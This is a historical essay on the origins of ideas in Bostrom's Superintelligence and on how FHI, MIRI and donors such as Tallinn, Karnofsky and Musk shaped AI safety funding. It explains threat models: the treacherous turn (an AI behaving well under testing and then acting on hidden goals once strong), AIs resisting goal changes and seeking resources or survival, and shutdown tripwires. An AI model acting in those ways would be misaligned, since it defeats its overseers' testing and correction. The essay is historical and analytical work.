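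Many AI researchers were hostile. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, attributed the fears to a "Frankenstein complex." Another leading researcher said there was no more reason to worry about AI than about overpopulation on Mars. Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, thought it ridiculous to discuss such things when AI was "eons away." Jaron Lanier, a technology writer at Microsoft, thought the debate was really about religion. An unnamed Oxford academic who had worked with Bostrom told the Financial Times that runaway superintelligence was not among the ten greatest threats to humanity.

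Etzioni's position was milder than his phrase suggests. He told Khatchadourian that the field would one day have to face these questions and that much of the disagreement was about timing. He did not rule out being wrong, but wanted to see evidence.

This reception supports part of the case for FHI. Prominent researchers who might once have ignored the subject were now explaining why they rejected it, and they had Bostrom in mind. But Khatchadourian also found that the book had helped polarize the debate, which made it harder for researchers with moderate views to speak up. Some people who thought the problem deserved attention did not want to be taken for believers in an approaching apocalypse.

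### Who acted on it?

Of the famous people who praised the book, Musk did the most to act on it. In January 2015, five months after his post, he pledged $10 million for research on AI safety. Brundage and Khatchadourian report that $1.5 million of his money went to FHI for a center under Bostrom. Sandberg says FHI's researchers received a total of $1.8 million in that round of grants. Ough describes Musk's donation as the first major funding for technical work on AI safety.

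The order of events fits the theory that the book persuaded Musk to donate, but doesn't prove it. He might already have been worried and found in Bostrom a respectable statement of his own view. Gates's praise is weaker evidence, since neither Khatchadourian nor Ough mentions any grant that resulted from it.

According to FHI's own accounts, its early funders gave it a little over £4 million between 2005 and 2016, or less than £400,000 a year, while Open Philanthropy's two later grants came to £14.9 million. Sandberg correctly writes that FHI's funding rose substantially "after the success of *Superintelligence*," but this timing doesn't show that the book caused the increase, because by 2017 Open Philanthropy had other reasons to care about AI.

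There is less evidence about companies. In April 2015, *Oxford Prof. Nick Bostrom wants companies like Google and Facebook to help* (Siegel, 2015) relayed a report that Bostrom believed major technology companies were listening to his warnings, though he was not a neutral judge of this. Sam Altman, who helped start OpenAI later that year, also praised the book. Neither Bostrom's impression nor Altman's praise shows that a company hired anyone to work on safety.

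A researcher could accept a good part of Bostrom's argument and still go on with his work, as Geoffrey Hinton did in 2015. At the Royal Society in London that year, Hinton told Bostrom that he did not expect human-level AI before 2070, and that he was "in the camp that is hopeless." He thought governments would use AI to terrorize people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet." Hinton also told Khatchadourian that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

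The book also came out at a very good time. Around 2010, larger datasets and cheap processors designed for video games had begun to make deep learning, a method that finds complex patterns in large amounts of data, much more effective. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT said that a machine able to describe an image would require another round of basic research, which he expected to take at least twenty years. A month later Google announced a program that wrote captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top." Poggio dismissed the captions as association without understanding, but researchers who had watched this happen had reason to reconsider how far away human-level AI was, whether or not they had read Bostrom.

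Khatchadourian suggests that these advances may explain why the book provoked a strong reaction. They are also the main difficulty in comparing the skeptical meeting at Asilomar with FLI's conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, where many leading researchers signed an open letter calling for work to make AI "robust and beneficial." Both Bostrom's book and several years of surprising progress came between the two meetings.

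### Prestige and content

MIRI's supporters can reply, with a good deal of truth, that Bostrom mostly lent Oxford's name to ideas other people had already worked out. Khatchadourian writes that *Superintelligence* "is not intended as a treatise of deep originality," and that Bostrom's achievement was to bring the rigor of analytic philosophy to a messy collection of ideas from the margins of academic life. Even the book's well-known comparison of intelligence levels, which places the village idiot and Einstein close together and a superintelligence far beyond both, follows Yudkowsky.

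But organizing scattered ideas was a contribution in itself, and readers noticed. The earlier literature, as Brundage describes it, consisted mostly of conference papers, wide-ranging essay collections and journalistic books such as James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013). He found *Superintelligence* clearer, more rigorous and more complete than any of them. Bostrom named his assumptions and showed which conclusions depended on them, so skeptics could say exactly where they thought the argument went wrong. Hanson had been making his objection to Yudkowsky since 2008, but it was newer for someone of Bengio's standing in machine learning to explain publicly why he doubted an intelligence explosion.

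Prestige alone can't explain the result either. Bostrom's earlier AI papers and *Global Catastrophic Risks* also carried Oxford's name, but they did not bring in large donors or persuade companies to hire safety researchers. Unlike them, the 2014 book was a full-length argument about AI alone, and it appeared when AI was visibly improving. It's difficult to say which of these differences mattered more.

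Sandberg recalls that, despite FHI's prestige, AI practitioners doubted there was any real science in AI safety, even as FHI's work on it expanded. Partly in response and partly out of their own interest, FHI's researchers published regularly at AI conferences. Sandberg believes this helped make technical safety research a credible field. If so, some of FHI's influence came from technical papers that few readers of *Superintelligence* saw.

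Sandberg's claims for the institute are fairly restrained. He writes that the book "helped spark" a global conversation about AI, and that FHI "formalized" discussions already under way in the small AI safety community, including those about orthogonality and instrumental convergence. He says one of FHI's key roles was to provide a stable home for research, where people in new fields could visit, talk and meet each other. That role may be a better argument for the institute, as distinct from its director, than the book's influence on Silicon Valley. Bostrom might have written about superintelligence wherever he worked, but without FHI he would probably have taken longer and had fewer people around to point out his mistakes.

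## Which ideas came from whom

Bostrom hid very little about where he got the ideas in *Superintelligence* (2014), though one online critic called the book "Eliezer with the serial numbers filed off and an Oxford logo added," accusing him of taking his main ideas from Eliezer Yudkowsky and hiding the source. Bostrom had stated one of the most important ideas himself in 1998, when Yudkowsky argued against it. Yudkowsky originated some of the others, and several came from other people.

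### Citations and acknowledgements

Bostrom lists nine works by Yudkowsky in his bibliography, from *Creating Friendly AI* to a 2013 report on the economics of an intelligence explosion. He quotes Yudkowsky by name and at length on the village idiot and Einstein, and on the monsters on old science fiction covers. The index lists 17 pages for Yudkowsky, more than for anyone else.

The acknowledgements are less helpful. Bostrom thanks 60 people for discussions, including Yudkowsky. He also thanks 11 people, some of them on the longer list, for especially detailed comments. This group includes Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running MIRI, but not Yudkowsky. Bostrom warns that "the influences are too many to fully document" and adds that ideas also spread from the unfinished book into wider conversation. A 2012 blog post that resembles a passage in the book could therefore be the source of that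 passage or have drawn on ideas from the draft.

Bostrom also drew on Robin Hanson and Carl Shulman. Hanson supplied the estimates of how long the world economy took to double in different eras, from 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers to 6.3 years in industrial society. Shulman, whose papers SIAI published, had written about groups of copied minds that act almost as a single organism, a subject Bostrom discusses in his chapter on worlds with many competing AIs.

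### The Extropians exchange of December 1998

In December 1998, neither institute existed. Yudkowsky was 19, and Bostrom was 25 and at the London School of Economics. Yudkowsky had argued on the Extropians list that nobody knows what is objectively right, and that people should therefore press ahead and create superintelligent beings who could find out.

Bostrom (1998) replied on 4 December, in a thread called *Singularity: Individual, Borg, Death?*, that people already know some moral truths, such as that it is wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun. He argued that if human survival also matters morally, it isn't obvious that people should cause a singularity regardless of the consequences. He thought they should wait a year if that would greatly improve everyone's chances of living through it.

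Yudkowsky (1998) replied the same day, saying that people could leave such questions to the superintelligences. If human survival really was a moral good, he argued, the same reasoning would bind the superintelligences. If morality did not bind them, he wrote, "we have a REAL problem," but he saw no way to find out "short of trying it."

Bostrom's next message is archived as a quotation in a reply by Yudkowsky (1998), dated 6 December. "I am not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral," Bostrom wrote. He noted that some very intelligent people are very wicked, and he didn't see why wickedness should become impossible above a certain level of intelligence. A superintelligence might well recognize good and bad, but whether it would act accordingly was "a different question." He concluded that people should build strong moral drives into it, preferably ones that placed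 great value on human survival.

Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer." He wanted an AI to look for the correct morality, whatever that turned out to be, and thought it would be immoral to ensure that superintelligences were kind to humans. He also made an objection that has held up much better. He asked Bostrom to define "human." If the programmers got the definition slightly wrong, an AI ordered to preserve human life might keep people alive for trillions of years, forbid them to alter themselves even to relieve their boredom, and leave them "endlessly screaming."

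The next day Bostrom (1998) judged that risk "pretty slim." He expected a superintelligence to understand how people meant their moral rules to apply, and he suggested extra safeguards, such as a clause letting humans overrule the other rules by democratic decision. He hoped to spend the Christmas holiday writing a paper on controlling a superintelligence, but the paper does not seem to have appeared. On 8 December Bostrom (1998) told another member of the list that coercion was the wrong approach: "If nobody wants to commit crimes, you don't need any police." He thought the solution was to choose a superintelligence's values so that it would not want to hurt anyone.

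These messages are strong evidence that Bostrom did not learn from Yudkowsky that a highly intelligent machine could have bad motives. They don't show that Yudkowsky got his whole understanding of the problem from Bostrom, because Yudkowsky saw something Bostrom had missed, which was how badly things could go if an AI followed a flawed rule to the letter. Each later accepted the other's point. In the early 2000s Yudkowsky stopped trusting superintelligences to be moral, and in 2014 Bostrom wrote that the control problem looked "quite difficult" and that humanity would probably get only one chance to solve it.

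### The intelligence explosion

The idea that machines might outthink people is older than either man. Wilks (2019), an AI researcher lecturing at Gresham College in London, quotes the computing pioneer Alan Turing's 1951 warning that people might keep such machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments," but should still, as a species, feel "greatly humbled." I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion followed in 1965.

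Yudkowsky and Hanson's 2008 debate was the fullest early argument about how fast an intelligence explosion might happen. The fourth chapter of *Superintelligence* covers much of the same ground, and the critic's case is strongest here. One shared term is "overhang," a stock of resources that already exists when an AI becomes able to use them, so that it can leap ahead without waiting for anyone to produce more. Yudkowsky had defined resource overhangs in the debate.

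Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of overhang. There is a hardware overhang if enough computers already exist to run a great many fast copies of human-level software when programmers write it. A content overhang is material, such as the internet, that an AI could absorb once it was able to understand it. An algorithm overhang, which he considers less likely, is a set of improvements to the program that someone has designed in advance.

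To illustrate a content overhang, he imagines an AI that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at the speed of a computer. It knows much less than an adult, so at first it is only about as good as a person at solving problems overall. Within a few weeks it has read everything in the Library of Congress and is far ahead of any human, although nobody has improved its algorithms. The paragraph that names the three overhangs has no citations.

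The rest of the vocabulary matches less exactly. In his 2008 posts, Yudkowsky used "optimization power" to mean a mind's ability to steer the world toward the outcomes it prefers. In his fraction for the speed of improvement, Bostrom uses it to mean only the effort put into improving the system. The denominator, "recalcitrance," seems to be Bostrom's own term. He cites one of Yudkowsky's posts from the debate, "Sustained Strong Recursion."

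Bostrom also extended the analysis by considering an AI that combines a specialized problem solver with a general reasoner and uses whichever gives the better answer. Engineers might improve the general reasoner for a long time without changing the system's results, because the specialized solver is still ahead. Once the general reasoner overtakes it, the whole system suddenly begins to improve at the general reasoner's pace. Outside observers would have thought progress was very hard until shortly before it became fast.

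### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

Bostrom has the best claim to the orthogonality thesis, the view that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any goal. His message of 6 December 1998 is the earliest known version in the AI debate, though it is narrower than the later thesis because it concerns only moral motives. The idea has a long history in philosophy; David Hume held in the eighteenth century that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire.

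In February 1999, Yudkowsky and Bostrom argued about whether a superintelligence would have goals. Yudkowsky thought it probably would not, because he saw goals as an accident of how human minds are built. Bostrom (1999), in the thread *Posthuman mind control*, thought Yudkowsky was confusing goals with emotions. A shrewd military commander can do his job without feeling anything, but he has to know that he is trying to defeat the enemy. In Bostrom's view, acting intelligently means acting for a purpose, so any intelligent system must have a goal.

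Bostrom named the thesis and defended it at length in a 2012 paper that became part of the book. By then he had an answer for philosophers who believe that a fully rational being would have to be moral. He wrote that they may be right, but that by "intelligence" he meant only skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A machine could have that skill without being fully rational, and it would be just as dangerous. Yudkowsky had meanwhile come to agree with the thesis, and his 2008 chapter argued for it with the giant cheesecake example. The chapter was published four years before Bostrom's paper, so Bostrom's claim to have had the idea first depends partly on a mailing-list message that few people read.

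Neither institute was the main source of the instrumental convergence thesis, which says that AIs with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources. In an endnote, Bostrom credits "two pioneering papers" by Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist. Omohundro presented the first at SIAI's Singularity Summit in 2007 and published the second, "The Basic AI Drives," in 2008. He argued that advanced AI systems will have these tendencies unless their designers deliberately counteract them.

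Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist. Most people have good reason to file a tax return, he pointed out, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. He also thought an AI would usually protect its goals from change, but that if others could inspect those goals, it might adopt a real commitment to keeping promises so that they would make deals with it. An AI would usually try to become more intelligent too, but might not if it had access to reliable expert advice.

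Parts of this idea predate Omohundro. In 2001, Yudkowsky discussed the skeptic's story of an AI that seizes the solar system to solve the Riemann hypothesis, which is about acquiring resources for an unrelated goal. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that an AI devoted to paperclips would resist any attempt to change its goal. SIAI also published a paper by Shulman on Omohundro's drives in 2010, two years before Bostrom published his own. SIAI gave Omohundro a platform and followed up his work, which supports crediting SIAI more than Yudkowsky personally.

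### Who thought of the paperclips?

Yudkowsky made the earliest known public mention of the paperclip example on 11 March 2003, when he wrote to the Extropians list about an intelligence "devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips." He didn't explain the example or present it as new. Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Germany that began in late July, and it appeared on his website in early August. But he must have written it some time before the conference, so the five-month gap doesn't prove that Yudkowsky thought of the example first. Bostrom's paper cites *Creating Friendly AI* but credits nobody for the paperclips.

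Yudkowsky said in a 2018 podcast that the idea was his. He also remembers describing it in more detail in an earlier message. In 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find that message, but nobody seems to have collected the money. LessWrong's wiki entry on the paperclip maximizer once traced the example to conversations between the two men in about 2003, but editors later changed it to name only Yudkowsky.

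Bostrom and Yudkowsky may have had different examples in mind. In Bostrom's paper, which gives the version most people know, well-meaning programmers give the AI the wrong goal, and it carries out that goal. According to the current *paperclip maximizer* entry, Yudkowsky later described programmers who tried to give the AI some other goal, but its internal processes settled on one that looks completely arbitrary to humans. The entry now calls the example a "squiggle maximizer" to avoid the confusion. Yudkowsky's message of March 2003 is too brief to show which version he meant then.

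The lesson in Bostrom's version is much older than the paperclip example. In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots built to obey people and guard them from harm interfere in every part of life and lobotomize anyone who resists. Norbert Wiener made the same point in a 1960 article in *Science*, which Bostrom cites. He warned that people who start a machine they can't easily stop should be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

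### Extrapolated volition and the treacherous turn

Coherent extrapolated volition is undisputedly Yudkowsky's idea. It proposes that an AI should work out what humankind would want if it knew more and thought further. Bostrom devotes about six pages to it. But Bostrom (1999) had already suggested, in February of that year, giving a superintelligence the desire to interpret its values "the way its human creators intended them." Both proposals leave the AI to work out much of what it should value, an approach that Bostrom calls "indirect normativity" in his book.

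The proposals differ over whose wishes count. The AI Bostrom proposed in 1999 would try to work out what its programmers had meant, while Yudkowsky's might conclude that humankind would want something no programmer had imagined. Bostrom made Yudkowsky's proposal his main example, but he also considered a rival, that an AI should do whatever is morally right. Yudkowsky had defended a similar view against him in 1998.

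Bostrom coined the term "treacherous turn" for a danger that makes tests of an AI unreliable, since the AI may behave well in a laboratory only because it knows it is in one. An AI with bad goals has a reason to behave well while it is weak, because its makers could otherwise switch it off or change it. Once it is strong enough to stop them, it acts on the goals it had all along.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky had discussed a similar problem in 1999. Bostrom suggested that confinement or close monitoring would be adequate for AI of roughly human level, and that only malicious minds far beyond that level would be dangerous. Yudkowsky (1999) objected that the AI's goals would still have to last until it reached that later stage. He expected that any goals programmers chose arbitrarily would keep changing as the AI developed, whereas in a treacherous turn the AI's goals stay the same and its opportunities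 change.

Yudkowsky came closer. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he ruled out any safeguard that works only while an AI is weak, and in his 2008 chapter he warned that a design can appear to work in one setting and then fail in another. Either failure could happen without the AI planning to deceive anyone. Bostrom put the AI's strategy at the center of the problem and gave the problem a memorable name.

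### Priority, development and persuasion

| Idea | Earliest known statement | Fullest early statement | Dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Good, 1965 | Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008 | Whether Bostrom's fourth chapter owes more to the debate than he cites |
| Orthogonality thesis | Bostrom, 1998 | Bostrom, 2012 | Yudkowsky rejected it in 1998, but argued for it in print before Bostrom's paper |
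| Instrumental convergence | Omohundro, 2007, with partial versions from 2001 | Omohundro, 2008; Bostrom, 2012 | Little |
| Paperclip example | Yudkowsky, March 2003 | Bostrom, summer 2003 | Who thought of it, and what it was meant to show |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Yudkowsky, 2004 | Yudkowsky, 2004 | None |
| Treacherous turn | Unclear; Yudkowsky gave related warnings from 2001 | Bostrom, 2014 | Little |

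Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky clearly originated more of the ideas than the other. The two oldest and broadest ideas, that machines might improve themselves past human control and that they might carry out the wrong purpose, came from Good, Wiener and their generation. Of the newer ideas, Bostrom has the better claim to orthogonality and Yudkowsky to extrapolated volition.

Yudkowsky did more than Bostrom to develop the ideas, at least until 2008. Bostrom may have seen in 1998 that a superintelligence would need the right values, but Yudkowsky wrote a book-length treatment of the problem while Bostrom's Christmas paper remained a plan. Bostrom's share of this work grew from about 2009, as he tested the arguments, added exceptions and fitted them together for his book.

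Bostrom did more to persuade academics and the general public, but Yudkowsky's posts had persuaded a smaller, more committed readership before Bostrom's book came out. In a case study for REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, Oxford credited the book and FHI's related work with changing public understanding of AI risk and making AI safety a focus for philanthropists. Such case studies help determine how much public money British universities receive, so Oxford had a reason to make strong claims.

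People who knew the field could see the overlap between Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's ideas. Goertzel's *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015) reviewed Bostrom's book together with a collection of Yudkowsky's posts and compared their arguments. Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have regarded the book as a copy. *Nick Bostrom's book Superintelligence*, a reference page he wrote with others, describes it as the original introduction to alignment theory in book form.

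Even a complete record of who said what first would not show who changed anyone's priorities. Wiener published his warning in a leading scientific journal, but four decades passed before anyone founded an organization to work on the problem. Bostrom's 1998 message went directly to Yudkowsky, who would later do the most to spread the idea, but Yudkowsky rejected it. When he co-founded SIAI nineteen months later, he still hoped to speed up the arrival of superintelligence, and he changed his mind only in late 2002.

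People can also change others' priorities with borrowed ideas, or in conversations that leave no record. Bostrom thanks 60 people for discussions, including two donors, Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk, and two founders of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. All four had therefore talked with him about the subject before they could have read the finished book.

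## What moved funders

Donors leave a better record than readers do because their gifts have dates and amounts. Two of the most important donors, Jaan Tallinn and Holden Karnofsky, also wrote down their reasons while they were still making up their minds. Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities, and went on to lead Open Philanthropy. He is the best single witness on what moved donors because he heard the argument from MIRI's supporters in 2007, rejected it, and changed his mind about eight years later.

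### Peter Thiel

Thiel, who co-founded PayPal, was one of SIAI's first rich donors. In February 2006 he put up $100,000 to match other people's gifts, and in May 2007 he supplied half of a $400,000 matching fund. Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*, a profile on a website about life extension, puts his foundation's total gifts at more than $1,627,000. The site is a weak source for an exact sum, but MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists the Thiel Foundation among donors who have each given at least $500,000.

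Thiel probably thought he was helping to build advanced AI. According to the same profile, he considered the singularity important and desirable. A speaker biography from Southern Methodist University says he funds SIAI's "artificial intelligence research" and a project to build floating cities, and doesn't mention any danger. In 2006 SIAI still meant to build a superintelligence itself, so a donor could have supported it because he wanted advanced AI, not only because he feared it. Thiel joined its advisory board and took part in the first Singularity Summit that May. FHI was only months old when he made the first of these gifts and had no known part in them.

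Thiel's money mattered because SIAI was tiny. In an interview with GiveWell (2011), SIAI's staff said Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 a year and Michael Vassar $60,000, while some visiting fellows received only room and board. At that salary, Thiel's first $100,000 would have paid Yudkowsky for more than a year. Thiel's gifts helped Yudkowsky keep writing, but they are poor evidence that anyone had convinced Thiel AI was dangerous.

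Thiel later turned against the people he had supported. In 2024 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he didn't like effective altruists or "luddites" but thought they were winning the argument about AI, according to the transcript in *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024). Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* reports that in a September 2025 talk he described this century's Antichrist as a person who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta [Thunberg] or Eliezer [Yudkowsky]." These remarks are consistent with his having donated in the hope of faster AI, though they don't prove what he thought in 2006.

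### Jaan Tallinn

The evidence about Tallinn is much better. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published an edited record of a phone call from that May and the emails that followed. Tallinn said that SIAI was "the first group to bring this problem to my attention," and that pointing it out was by far the institute's most important contribution. The AI developers he had talked to were not necessarily aware of the problem.

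Tallinn put the chance that people would die in an AI disaster "in double digits." He compared humanity to a terminally ill patient, who would not be helped by the argument that it might be too early to look for a cure. He admitted that he knew little about SIAI's research output. He wanted SIAI to develop practical tools, such as "tripwires," hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it began to behave unexpectedly.

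Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was also on the call. He thought Tallinn's comparison of the work to defusing a bomb assumed too much, since there might be no bomb, it might look nothing like what they imagined, or their attempts to defuse it might set it off. He suspected that the concepts of friendly and unfriendly AI were too vague to apply to whatever actually happened.

SIAI had reached Tallinn first, but by 2011 he also treated Bostrom as an authority. He quoted Bostrom on the call, and when Karnofsky raised a hard question by email, Tallinn hoped to ask Bostrom about it in person the following week. A conference that FHI paid for that January also brought Yudkowsky's ideas to AI developers. Tallinn repeated a remark made there by Moshe Looks, an AI developer at Google, who had advised other developers to listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right."

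Tallinn thought SIAI already had enough money for what it was doing, and that the world needed many more groups like it than the two to five he knew of. His later giving followed this view. He co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, and he sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety, according to SCAI's conference biography, *Jaan Tallinn*.

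MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists $1.63 million from Tallinn and another $3.37 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes mostly his money. EA Crux Project's *Longtermist Funders*, an online directory, puts that fund's grants since 2019 at $141 million. If this is roughly right, MIRI has received only a few percent of the money Tallinn has given away or directed, though he says MIRI first alerted him to the problem.

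### Karnofsky's case against SIAI

Karnofsky met Vassar, Carl Shulman and others from their circle in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell. He described what followed in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (2016). The group told him about Yudkowsky's view that a powerful AI might not share human values, and sent him to an essay in which Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk was the most promising way to do good. He therefore encountered both men's ideas at about the same time.

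In 2007 he accepted more of the argument than his later criticism might suggest. He agreed that extremely powerful AI was possible in principle and saw no particular reason to assume it would be friendly. But he felt unqualified to judge whether SIAI's work was important, so he looked for experts who endorsed it and found hardly any. He concluded that the experts probably had strong objections they hadn't bothered to write down. He was also put off that SIAI's staff thought they might build a human-level AI themselves, well ahead of everyone else.

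He gave an interim verdict on GiveWell's blog (2010). He wrote that artificial intelligence carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame many people laughed off any discussion of them. But he did not think SIAI was a strong opportunity for donors.

Two years later, Karnofsky (2012) set out his objections in full in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Even if SIAI built what it believed to be a Friendly AI, and a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people checked the argument for its safety, he put the chance of a disaster above 90 percent. This was because, by SIAI's own reasoning, a small error could be fatal, and nobody would have tested the theory by experiment before the world's safety depended on it.

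He also thought SIAI had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a "tool." Google Maps is a tool because it works out the best route and displays it but does not drive the car. An "agent" would also act on the result. Both calculate which action would best serve some aim, given the available data, so a programmer who can separate the calculation from the action can leave the action out. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work as a tool, since practically all existing software could. A tool would have no reason to trick its user, and people could ask it for help with any remaining safety problem. If he was right, most of SIAI's theory was unnecessary and might do harm by encouraging people to build agents.

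Tallinn had already answered part of this in their emails, where he argued that someone could connect the tool to a simple program that kept asking it for advice and carried out that advice automatically. He imagined a program that asked what data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that a tool that powerful would be enormously dangerous, but he worried more about a person using it to take over the world.

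FHI's technical work didn't persuade him either. He complained that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, in a 2012 paper on question-answering AI, also assumed that the system would be an agent, though a confined one.

The rest of the critique was about SIAI as an organization. Karnofsky saw several signs of ineffectiveness and no evidence that its staff suited the task they had chosen. He thought withholding money would probably serve SIAI's mission better than giving more. Luke Muehlhauser, SIAI's director, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were correct or that SIAI had never answered them clearly in writing. Karnofsky counted this in SIAI's favor. He also called the reduction of existential risk "a fairly promising area for philanthropy" and planned to investigate it further, so he was open to the cause two years before *Superintelligence* appeared.

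### What changed his mind

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began to meet more people who worked on machine learning. He got the impression that their colleagues mostly had no interest in MIRI's subject, or avoided it for fear of seeming unserious. They didn't seem to have the strong objections he had assumed they had.

In January 2014 he and his colleagues began a brief investigation of the risks of AI. That June he wrote that the lack of work on the subject was probably unjustified, and that if it was, he hoped to make the cause a priority. *Superintelligence* came out the next month.

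Karnofsky had skimmed Bostrom's book before its release. He found its message "very similar to" MIRI's arguments, though clearer and more careful, and he expected AI researchers to ignore it or attack it. The reaction greatly surprised him. Public figures praised the book, and the textbook author Stuart Russell agreed that there was a "value alignment problem." The criticisms Karnofsky read did not seem compelling to him. His best guess had been that experts had an unstated objection based on the difference between tools and agents, but he saw no researchers make that argument. Friends in the field gave him the impression that many of Bostrom's points were new to their colleagues.

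Open Philanthropy's staff then paused their investigation to wait for FLI's conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Reports from the conference convinced Karnofsky that his guess about strong unspoken objections had been wrong. He decided that the subject had no established experts because it didn't belong to any branch of computer science, and that nobody had clearly thought about it more than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff.

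He called this new view of the experts the most important factor in his change of mind, but he named several others in his 2016 account:

- **Machine learning.** Karnofsky learned more about deep learning and about reinforcement learning, in which a program finds out by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Reinforcement learning seemed likely to make agents easier to build than tools. Deep learning systems were also very hard to inspect, so a user might not be able to check a tool's reasoning.
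- **Effective altruists.** He had thought of the people he met in 2007 as ambitious and impractical. By 2016 he considered effective altruists the closest thing Open Philanthropy had to a peer group. Shulman's reasoning particularly impressed him.
- **MIRI itself.** It had become better run and more focused.
- **Speculative projects in general.** He read about the history of philanthropy and science, and decided that people had sometimes achieved a lot by reasoning far ahead of the evidence. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham, for example, had taken many positions that seemed repugnant in his day and look farsighted now.

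Talking to staff at MIRI and FHI also cleared up a misunderstanding. Many of the supporters he had met argued that MIRI deserved money even if its chance of success was infinitesimal, because so much was at stake. He rejected that argument, and he found that staff at both institutes mostly didn't use it and thought the dangers were fairly likely.

Karnofsky acknowledged that some of these causes reinforced one another. He trusted effective altruists more because they seemed to have been right about AI, and he took their arguments about AI more seriously because he trusted them. He also shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had moved from FHI to Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky thought his changing social circle had a relatively minor influence on him, though people are not always good judges of what influences them.

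### Why both sides can cite Karnofsky

MIRI's supporters can point out that Holden Karnofsky first heard of the problem from people promoting MIRI's views. He already agreed in 2007 that a powerful AI might not share human values. He had been arguing with MIRI's supporters for years, so he was unusually well prepared to notice how experts responded to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. By his own account, the book that impressed those experts had much the same message as MIRI.

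FHI's supporters can reply that all this effort hadn't produced a grant. Karnofsky was curious, liked reading *Overcoming Bias* and enjoyed the company of its writers, but in 2012 he still advised donors not to give. He wrote that his "most dramatic update" about the experts came from the publication of *Superintelligence* and the reaction to it.

The details suggest that FHI did more than MIRI to change Karnofsky's mind in 2014. He already knew the argument, but he lacked evidence of how experts would respond to it because they were ignoring MIRI. Bostrom's book helped by getting them to respond, not by out-arguing Yudkowsky. The book wasn't the only cause of their response, since Russell made up his own mind and AI was improving quickly.

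His June 2014 statement weakens FHI's claim somewhat. He was already leaning toward prioritizing the cause before the book came out, mainly because of conversations in San Francisco. Without the book, he might have reached the same conclusion a year or two later, or kept waiting for an expert to take up the subject.

Karnofsky wrote most of this with hindsight, to explain his own decisions. But the blog post, the transcript, the critique and the June 2014 note confirm the main stages, and he credited people on both sides. Few other accounts of how someone came to care about alignment are as well supported.

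One smaller donor came to a similar view. In *The AI Safety Landscape*, a post on his investment blog, Peter (2016) wrote that Bostrom's book had slightly disappointed him because it had little effect on discussions among people who already cared about the subject. But he said it had greatly increased the number of people willing to express concern. Peter thought they were comfortable citing Bostrom because Bostrom looked "sufficiently academic and neutral," while similar arguments from MIRI didn't. He gave MIRI a smaller share of the credit, for moving its research closer to mainstream machine learning.

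### The Puerto Rico conference and Musk's gift

The conference that Karnofsky's colleagues were waiting for brought 79 people, including FHI researchers, to Puerto Rico for three days of talks. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) thanks Tallinn for paying for it "single handedly." FLI had ties to both camps. SIAI had drawn in Tallinn, who was one of FLI's founders. FLI's president, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, had written a paper with Bostrom in 2005 on how to estimate the risk of a doomsday catastrophe.

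FLI lists three main results. The participants wrote a document on research priorities, which became the basis for a grant program. An open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial" had over 8,600 signatures by the end of the year. Elon Musk announced that he would give $10 million.

The letter's early signers included the heads of AI research at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft and the founders of DeepMind. It probably appealed to them partly because they had to agree to very little. Karnofsky thought its statements were too broad to count as a clear endorsement of the arguments in *Superintelligence*, and a researcher could sign it while thinking only of software bugs.

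Musk gave the letter as his reason for donating. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, which announced the grants in July 2015, quotes him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." He said he agreed with them and so was committing the money that day. The Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015), published the day after that announcement, also stressed its own institution's contribution, presenting FHI's growth as following from Bostrom's book.

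Both could be right. Musk had already praised the book, so he was worried before he saw the letter. The letter gave him an occasion to act. It also showed that respectable scientists were willing to do the work, which gave him a reason to think money could accomplish something.

### Who got the FLI grants

About 300 researchers and teams applied for a total of $105 million. FLI planned to spend $6 million of Musk's money on this round and keep the other $4 million for later. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, its staff saw the round as an important step for a new field. They also thought it was too early to be confident about which lines of research would succeed.

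On 1 July 2015 the Future of Life Institute announced 37 winners of its AI safety grants. It has given the total as $7.1 million, about $7 million and, in *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, $6.5 million. The individual awards in its annual report add up to $6.7 million.

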